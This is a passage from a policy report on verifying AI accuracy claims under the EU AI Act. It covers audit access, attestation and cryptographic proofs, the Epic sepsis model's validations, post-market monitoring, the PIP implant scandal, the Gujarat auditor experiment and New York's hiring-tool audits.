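*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. It also describes query access as working for any type of model, carrying less risk than deeper access, and measuring the system's actual behaviour. The remaining question is which audits need deeper access.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks for accuracy claims, because Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with worst cases. An accuracy figure is an average over many cases, which an assessor can measure without seeing inside the model. For robustness claims, the access needed depends on the claim. If the provider specifies the disturbance, such as a given amount of noise, a tester can apply it and count the errors through queries alone, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes. Testing a claim that no small disturbance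 will fool the system calls for full access.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report experiments that support this division. They trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, then trained "probes", programs that act as the auditor, to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap resembles an accuracy figure because it is calculated from averages of the model's outputs. The models were far simpler than commercial products, but the reason for the result should apply to those too.

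The same researchers found the opposite when a dishonest developer swapped some of the model's answers. Probes given only the final predictions did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. Adding scores raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, so the probes still often failed to distinguish honest answers from altered ones.

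A provider that runs the system on its own servers and can recognise the test could alter the answers. In a test with 200 positive cases, correcting ten answers by hand would raise the sensitivity from 90% to 95%. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta worked out which search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scams in its public ad library, and deleted the adverts those searches found. The researchers propose making the provider answer a much larger set of cases without learning which ones the auditor will use. To cheat, the provider would then have to alter many more answers, and the auditor would be more likely to catch it. An assessor who can run the software on a separate computer avoids the problem.

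### Is the tested system the one on sale?

A checksum is the simplest way to link a test to a product. NIST's *nec+0016 ELFT Report Card* (2026), on fingerprint software from NEC, lists one for each program file that the company submitted. A customer could check its own files against the list in seconds. NIST uses MD5 checksums, which are good at catching accidental mix-ups, but experts can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. An assessor who suspects deliberate substitution should use a stronger type, such as SHA-256.

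Checksums don't help if the customer never receives the files. Many companies sell access to a system on their own servers and could switch to a cheaper version after the test. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies what ran inside.

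Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a testing system on this principle (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The provider loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data, so neither sees the other's secrets. The sealed environment runs the test, and the chip signs a record that ties the result to checksums of the model, code and data. When a customer later uses the service, a similar environment checks that the model has the same checksum and sends proof with each answer.

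The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. It could hold only a compressed version of the language model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, so an attestation for the compressed version would be poor evidence about the full model.

Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), working at the company Confidential.ai, found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the loss on the later B200 was about 1–3% with a good configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. The main weakness now is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have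 repeatedly found ways to attack such chips.

Cryptographic proofs avoid that reliance. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of model parameters without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that those parameters gave particular answers to the test cases. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for several types of small model and showed how to combine the proofs into one statement about accuracy. A customer who doubts an answer can later demand a proof that the same parameters produced it.

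Although these proofs are quick to check, they take a long time to make. The delay is tolerable for a small model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) cites a 250-second proof of a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 images. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over about 2,000 tokens. If hiring software built on that model read 2,000 CVs of this length, with one pass each, the proofs would take almost 19 days on one graphics processor.

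*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged that the proofs require far too much computation for the largest models. The amount required is falling fast, though. Xia and colleagues also list a result from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That is about 20 times as fast per token as the 13-billion-parameter example, although the hardware and settings differ.

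### A valid proof about unsuitable data

Hardware attestations and cryptographic proofs can establish that a particular model scored 94% on a particular file of cases, but not that the file contains the right cases. The stadium company could produce a valid proof of its score on office staff three metres from a camera. Wrong labels would also go undetected, because the labels are part of the input.

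A dishonest provider can earn a valid accuracy certificate by preparing its model for a known set of test cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) created models that were certified as over 99% accurate on such a set but scored under 30% on fresh cases of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked as intended. Of the nine published certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable.

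Their remedy is to follow the order of an ordinary independent test. The provider commits to its model, and only then does the auditor draw test cases independent of the model and its training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that could fit this procedure, because it shows that committed parameters reach a stated score on a given set of inputs, which the auditor can choose. Someone still has to collect suitable cases and label them correctly.

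### Scarce data, cost and worn-out test sets

Getting fresh cases is often the hardest part of independent testing. Even at the melanoma rate in the NHS evaluation, an assessor would need about 8,000 new lesions to get 200 melanomas. An assessor who instead takes known melanomas from hospital archives must make sure the provider did not train its system on the same archives.

Independent tests also take time. The British government commissioned its test of police software in winter 2023, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, and published the results about two years later. It took that long even though London's police had already collected the photographs in 2022 to test another company's software. The volunteers had agreed to further use of their pictures for evaluating police face recognition. Hospital patients may not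 have given similar permission.

Confidentiality concerns can delay a test. A hospital may refuse to send images to an outsider, and a provider may fear for its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises or test the model through a restricted connection that prevents copying. They also point to the confidentiality agreements that financial auditors sign. For ordinary accuracy tests, the provider can avoid most of the risk by supplying a working copy of the model without revealing its parameters. Testing inside secure hardware also protects the hospital's images.

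An assessor's test cases become less useful each time they are reused on the same provider's system. If the assessor tells a provider which tumours its detector missed, the engineers can train the next version on similar images. Even if the assessor reports only scores, the provider can submit many versions and keep the one with the highest score, which may be due to luck. Keeping the images secret only partly protects NIST's tests from this effect, because NIST accepts new algorithms continually. Reusing a test set for a different vendor is safer. Cognitec's software could not have benefited from the earlier test of its competitor unless someone had passed on the images or detailed results.

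Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data that the provider has largely learned. An assessor can slow this learning by limiting the number of submissions, reporting only overall scores and replacing some of the cases each year. The new cases also help to detect whether the provider has learned the old ones. If a detector finds 192 of 200 tumours in the old images but only 180 of 200 in new images from the same hospitals, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The assessor should then rely on the new result, 90%, and stop using the old images.

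## Does a verified accuracy figure still hold once the system is in use?

An independent test measures how accurate one version of a system was on one set of cases. A hospital that buys the tumour detector a year later wants to know how accurate it will be on its own patients, who may be older or scanned on a different machine. The hospital's staff may also use the system differently, for instance by muting some of its alarms, and the provider may have released a new version. Differences in setting, use and version all matter for a sepsis model from the American company Epic Systems, which researchers have tested repeatedly since 2021. No notified body has assessed the model under the AI Act, but few commercial systems have such a long public record.

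### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's medical-record software. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

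In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, which means they tested the finished model on data its developer had not used. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

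The gap came from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, as well as from different patients. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Hospitals wanted a warning before clinicians recognised sepsis, so the Michigan figure was more useful to them.

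Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

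AUROC covers every threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the low score. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have risked missing even more than 67% of cases. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find each of those patients.

Later studies suggested why results varied so much. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs,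 so its predictions probably reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. The accuracy of such a model depends partly on how doctors work, and if they start ordering tests later, its warnings will come later too.

### A new version that performed as reported

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. They measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's figure held up. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

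A hospital could still go wrong by copying another hospital's settings. The researchers looked for the score at which the model found 60% of sepsis cases, and it differed widely:

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to find 60% of cases | Specificity | PPV | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15.4% |
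| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20.0% |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its cases. Sensitivity also depends on which patients are counted (last column). On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42% (0.60 × 0.699).

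The new version also looks stable, at least over a few months. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals between March and August 2024 and found no decline in its weekly AUROC. The overall AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, but 0.94 and 0.85 under two other common definitions. A hospital that checks a vendor's figure therefore has to use the vendor's definition, or it may mistake a difference in definitions for a decline in performance.

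These results don't apply to hospitals that kept the original version. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

### The same software with its alerts muted

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without retraining it, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. It first used the usual method, which takes the highest score from each stay, or from the eight hours before sepsis if the patient developed it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86.

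But a nurse has to respond to each alert when it appears, without knowing how the stay will end. So the researchers also tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to about 4%. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after the first, to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because a false alarm often muted a later, correct alert.

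The size of the drop depends on the scoring method. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions over a 12-hour window and got 0.75 to 0.85. Still, the muting result came from the same software and patients, so a vendor's correct figure can become irrelevant once a hospital changes a setting.

### Duties after the sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyse data on their system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the requirements, including the one on accuracy. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation, so a notified body can read it before the system is sold. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but in 2026 the European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months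 before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

Much of the data has to come from deployers. Under Article 26, they must monitor the system according to its instructions, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

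However, Article 26 doesn't require deployers to find out whether each answer was right. A hospital may send the provider thousands of log entries without saying which patients turned out to have cancer. It could also lawfully delete its logs after six months, while the Swedish mammography trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening. The log entry for a missed cancer could therefore be gone by the time the cancer is found.

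Certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, and the notified body can extend them only after a re-assessment. Accuracy can change a lot in four years, although surveillance audits may detect some of the change. Systems assessed under internal control, such as hiring software, have no certificate, so they have no expiry date.

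### When is a changed system a new system?

Article 43(4) of the Act, as reproduced on SpringLex (2024), requires a system to be reassessed after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will keep using it. Article 3(23) defines the term as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

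The definition covers only changes to the system. If a hospital starts to treat sicker patients and its unchanged detector misses more tumours, the duty to reassess does not arise, so monitoring has to catch the decline.

Under Annex VII, a provider planning a change that could affect compliance must tell its notified body, which decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For AI in products, the procedure depends on the law covering the product.

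Deciding whether a modified system is still the same system can be hard. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak among older people, the provider retrains it every night for a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its output. The hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists that the system is the same because its accuracy has stayed stable, but many of the clinicians disagree.

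Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same as long as it keeps its function, the commitments that define proper functioning (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and its level of performance on them. By this test, the triage software has probably become a new system, even if its accuracy is stable, because its commitments on fairness and explanation have changed. The exception is if the provider had planned the changes. The test is useful to an assessor because the provider must list the commitments in advance. Taken literally, though, it is too strict, since measured performance always varies a little and someone still has to decide how large a drop matters.

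The question also arises for copies in use at the same time. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for when two stand-alone AI systems count as the same. The four health systems in the table each ran a differently trained copy of Epic's model, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. If a vendor sold such a product in Europe, a single accuracy figure would not describe every copy, even if one certificate covered them all.

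### Changes planned in advance

The Act's exception for systems that keep learning after the sale applies only if the provider determined the changes beforehand and the conformity assessment covered them, according to Recital 128 in the copy published by DATUREX (2024), a German data-protection consultancy. The definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes in general, so a provider that retrains its model by hand every quarter could probably rely on that exclusion.

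The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes each intended change, the protocol for developing and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Annex IV of the AI Act requires a detailed description of planned changes and of the technical means for keeping the system compliant, but it doesn't set out a test protocol in the same way.

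In both cases an outsider approves a rule that the manufacturer later applies alone. The rule therefore has to be specific. An assessor can't check a promise to "improve the model as needed", but a provider could promise to release a retrained tumour detector only if it finds at least 93% of 500 new tumours and its specificity stays above 90%.

*AEGIS*, a 2026 framework for medical AI that changes in use, shows how such rules might work under American and European law. In its demonstration, a sepsis model went through 11 rounds of assessment on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. The framework rejects a version with a sensitivity below 65%, refers one from 65% up to 66% to clinicians, and raises an alarm if new data differ too much from the old.

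These thresholds are only illustrative, but they show why an assessor should check whether the test is large enough to support them. If 7% of the patients had sepsis, there would be about 285 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 66% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 71%. A test of that size can't reliably distinguish 65% from 66%.

### Updates to somebody else's model

A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not control when its system changes. Suppose a notified body certifies a diagnostic program that sends patients' notes to a large language model, and the supplier replaces that model six months later. The notified body examined the program with the old model, so its accuracy findings don't apply to the updated one. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change, so the program needs a new assessment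 if the provider had not planned for the update and it affects compliance.

A provider of hiring software would have to repeat its own assessment under internal control. Punzi and colleagues describe a shortage of information from model suppliers, and that shortage continues after the sale.

The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before the supplier withdraws it. Article 25 already requires a written agreement on information and technical access, and an assessor can check whether the agreement covers updates. The provider can also run a stored set of cases through the system every night. If about 5 of 500 stored CVs normally get a different recommendation from the night before, and one night 60 do, the model has probably changed.

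The provider then has to score the new answers against the reference labels, and overall accuracy may not show how many answers changed. If the new model corrects 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones, accuracy stays at 90%, but 30 applicants whom the old model judged correctly now get the wrong answer.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Monitoring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, and in credit and hiring many of them are never observed. Suppose a lender's system approves 600 of 1,000 applicants. Three years later, 570 have repaid and 30 have defaulted, so 95% of the approvals were right. Nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the system's accuracy across all 1,000 decisions could be anywhere from 57% (570 correct), if all of them would have, to 97% (970 correct), if none would have.

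The lender could narrow this range by lending to a random sample of the people the system rejects. If it approved 40 of the 400 this way and 24 repaid, about 60% of the rejections would probably be mistakes, and overall accuracy would be about 73%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 68% to 79%. The experiment costs money, and it puts some people into debt they can't repay. An employer can do something similar at less risk by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its software ranked low, although an interview is an uncertain guide to how well someone would do the job.

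Without such a sample, a provider can still track several things:

- whether the applicants, or the scores they receive, have changed since the test
- how often recruiters or loan officers overrule the system
- how selection rates differ between groups
- whether experts who judge a sample of cases without seeing the system's answers agree with it

None of these is an accuracy figure. If the share of applicants above the threshold rises from 20% to 35%, the system may have started scoring applicants too high, or better-qualified people may have applied. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same, for instance because the job now requires different skills.

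Even when outcomes are available, the system may have influenced them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore increase the chance that the alert is counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small in their study.

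### Checking the monitoring plan

An assessor can work out what a monitoring plan would detect before the system is sold, and can object if the plan would miss too much. Suppose the tumour detector's provider plans to review 20 confirmed tumours a month from one hospital, and to investigate whenever the detector has missed three or more. If sensitivity is still 95%, this will cause a false alarm in about 7.5% of months, or roughly once a year. If sensitivity has dropped to 85%, the plan has a 60% chance of detecting the drop in any given month and a 93% chance within three months. With only five tumours a month, the same rule would almost never trigger an investigation, even at 85% sensitivity.

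The assessor should also ask who will supply the cases, how long it will take to learn their outcomes, and what the provider will do after an alarm. A plan that names the person who can withdraw the product and the result that would lead them to do so is better than one that ends with "review the results", which commits the provider to very little.

The calculation assumes that the hospital finds and reports the missed tumours. An assessor can read a contract in which the hospital promises to do so, but only later records will show whether it did. The same is true of how staff respond to alerts and which patients the hospital puts through the system.

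A hospital can check part of this itself before it relies on the product. The Massachusetts hospitals ran Epic's model for more than five months without showing its scores to clinicians, then compared the scores with the patients' outcomes. A trial like this gives a hospital its own accuracy figure and lets it choose a threshold for its own patients. It can't show how nurses will react to the alerts, which the hospital can learn only after turning them on.

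## How reliable have paid third-party assessors been?

Few buyers can run a system silently for months before relying on it, as the Massachusetts hospitals did, so most depend on whoever assessed it before the sale. Under the AI Act, the provider usually chooses and pays that assessor. Notified bodies have no track record under the Act yet, so the best available guide is how they have done with other products and how paid auditors have done in other fields.

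### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to assess it under the Medical Devices Directive, the EU law of the time. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality management system, which it first approved in 1997. From 2004 it also examined the implants' design, because the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class. The design file listed only one filling, a medical silicone gel from Nusil. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland issued the design certificate on 15 March 2004, less than three weeks after PIP applied.

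By then PIP had been using a cheaper gel of its own for well over a year. The legal scholars Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP randomly filled some implants with the approved gel and others with industrial silicone. A woman could find out which she had only by having her implants removed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) mentions eight announced visits by TÜV Rheinland between 1998 and 2008. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before each audit. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* counts 13 checks from 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after their agency received information about possible problems in 2009. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide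 had the implants.

PIP's own figures contained evidence of the fraud. In 2004 the company bought no Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. An auditor could have noticed this if the purchase records were genuine, but accounts differ on whether they were. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to show the expected purchases of medical gel. The French courts, relying on the criminal investigation, found that PIP had deleted its purchases of the other gel from its database but had left the Nusil entries unchanged. If the courts are right, an auditor could have exposed the fraud by comparing the amount of Nusil gel bought with the number of implants made.

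The same kind of comparison works for AI. In the earlier example of the deleted X-rays, comparing the test set with the hospital's invoice for 1,200 images would show that 200 were missing.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the Directive required, and in February 2017, in case C-219/15, the Court of Justice gave three answers:

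- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the law, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- The purpose of its work is to protect patients, but national law determines whether they can claim damages from it.

The second answer is awkward because an assessor will come across little evidence if it makes few checks. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV Rheinland could have learned of the fraud, except from public sources, if it never had to make unannounced visits.

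Courts then reached opposite conclusions about the same company:

| Date | Court | Outcome for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| June 2017 | Germany's highest civil court (Schmitt) | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling quashed; case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, other claimants | Liable |
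| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Partly liable |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault upheld in the Aix case; the rest sent to Lyon |

According to an official reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the 2018 decision was based on the lower court's failure to ask whether PIP's accounts would have shown that its gel purchases bore no relation to the number of implants sold. The appeal judges in Aix considered that question in 2021 and found an "obvious discrepancy", as translated in DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). They held that this discrepancy called for unannounced visits, which would have uncovered the hidden gel.

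TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was complicated because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate one type of implant from the others, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. A full reconciliation would have required that work, but noticing a year without a single purchase would have taken much less. The appeal judges added that the auditors could have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but overturned the period of liability, which the appeal court had started in April 2001, before the fraud began.

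Differences in the evidence may partly explain why the German and French courts disagreed. The German courts worked from the premise that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, while the Aix appeal court found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department and should have noticed the anomaly. The two countries also have different rules of procedure and proof. Still, an assessor could unfortunately conclude from these rulings that inspecting less reduces its risk of liability.

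In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. It adds that the French criminal courts found it was a victim of the fraud, and that public authorities also missed the fraud for years. The company told the court that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. If so, complaints gave little warning. The same could happen with a tumour detector, since a missed tumour often leads to no complaint for years.

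### Surprise visits

The EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation in 2017 to replace the Directive. Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, presents it as partly a response to the implant scandal. Under Annex IX of the Regulation, the notified body must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or of material from production. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so it would have faced at least one such visit under this rule. The rules may change again, as *Convergence* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2026) reports that officials, companies and notified bodies discussed proposed reforms of the Regulation in September.

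Annex VII of the AI Act doesn't mention unannounced visits. For software, a surprise test would be more useful than a surprise visit. An assessor could obtain the product from one of the provider's customers, compare its checksum with that of the certified version, and run fresh cases through it. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the assessor could send the cases through an ordinary customer's account, so the provider can't easily recognise the test.

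### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The PIP case doesn't show how often assessors fail, because scandals attract more attention than the bad products that notified bodies turned away. Measuring reliability requires repeating a random sample of the assessors' work, as economists did for environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures emissions three times a year and reports to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use these private audit firms. They left about half under the usual system and changed four things for the rest:

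- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- A technical agency returned unannounced to repeat some measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a "back-check".
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

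Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many reported readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably did not take all the samples.

With the four changes, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Better auditors can't explain the improvement, because some auditors worked for both groups of factories at the same time and reported more truthfully in the group with the changes. Average emissions in that group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

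The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Other evidence from the study suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year.

Gujarat already had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed specified qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. The experiment added back-checks. Each reading had a 20% chance of being back-checked, so an auditor who filed ten false readings had an 89% chance of at least one back-check (1 − 0.8^10).

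### Does the result apply to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The 29% is not an estimate for notified bodies, which are mostly much larger than a local audit firm and have other business to protect. But the financial arrangement is the same, and the experiment is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt the reports of qualified people and that other terms can make the same people more honest.

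Because pollution limits are numbers, an auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false figure to help a client. The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a notified body could help a provider without writing anything false, by accepting a low threshold or being too easily satisfied with the provider's own tests. A back-check that only repeated the measurement would miss this leniency, so someone would also have to review the notified body's reasons.

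Back-checks of accuracy tests also have to allow for chance. Suppose a notified body tests a tumour detector on 200 tumours, and a second laboratory tests it on 200 others. If the true sensitivity is 95%, the two results will differ by more than this amount only about one time in 20:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 4.3 percentage points

One back-check will therefore rarely prove that an assessor was too generous, but many together can. Suppose that over 25 such systems, a notified body's results exceed the back-checks by an average of two percentage points. The margin for chance is then 4.3 / √25, or about 0.9 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A notified body that certifies three systems a year would need more than eight years to reach 25 comparisons. Regulators could learn more quickly by rerunning the original test on the stored cases, since the outputs should match almost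 exactly, but that would only confirm that the notified body reported its test honestly.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires outside audits of AI, though it doesn't set up a certification scheme. Employers that use automated tools to make employment decisions must arrange an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

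The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

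These are only possible violations, and they concern the city's enforcement rather than whether the auditors did their work honestly. According to the comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore harder to catch than one that published a poor audit.

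The scheme differs from conformity assessment in several ways. The employer arranges the audit, whereas the AI Act makes the software's provider responsible for the assessment. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, but the law sets no pass mark, and the auditor can't keep a product off the market. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees, so a published audit is not evidence for an accuracy claim.

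The enforcement problem could still recur in Europe. Most hiring software will go through internal control, and some providers will conclude that their program is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task. If they are wrong, an authority can object only after finding out that the program exists and what it does.

### Objections to private assessors, and the replies

Many of the critics' objections are about money. A provider can't apply to two notified bodies at once, but it can start with the one reputed to be the most lenient. Defenders reply that a notified body has much more to lose than one client's fee. Authorities can restrict or withdraw its designation, its accreditation is subject to review, and injured people can sue.

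The PIP case suggests that these threats are real but slow to take effect. In 2021, almost 11 years after the fraud came to light, the Aix court awarded 13,456 women a provisional €3,000 each, about €40 million in total. Two years later, part of that judgment went back to another court. In its 2023 statement, TÜV Rheinland still described its subsidiary as a notified body, so the scandal had not ended the subsidiary's work as an assessor.

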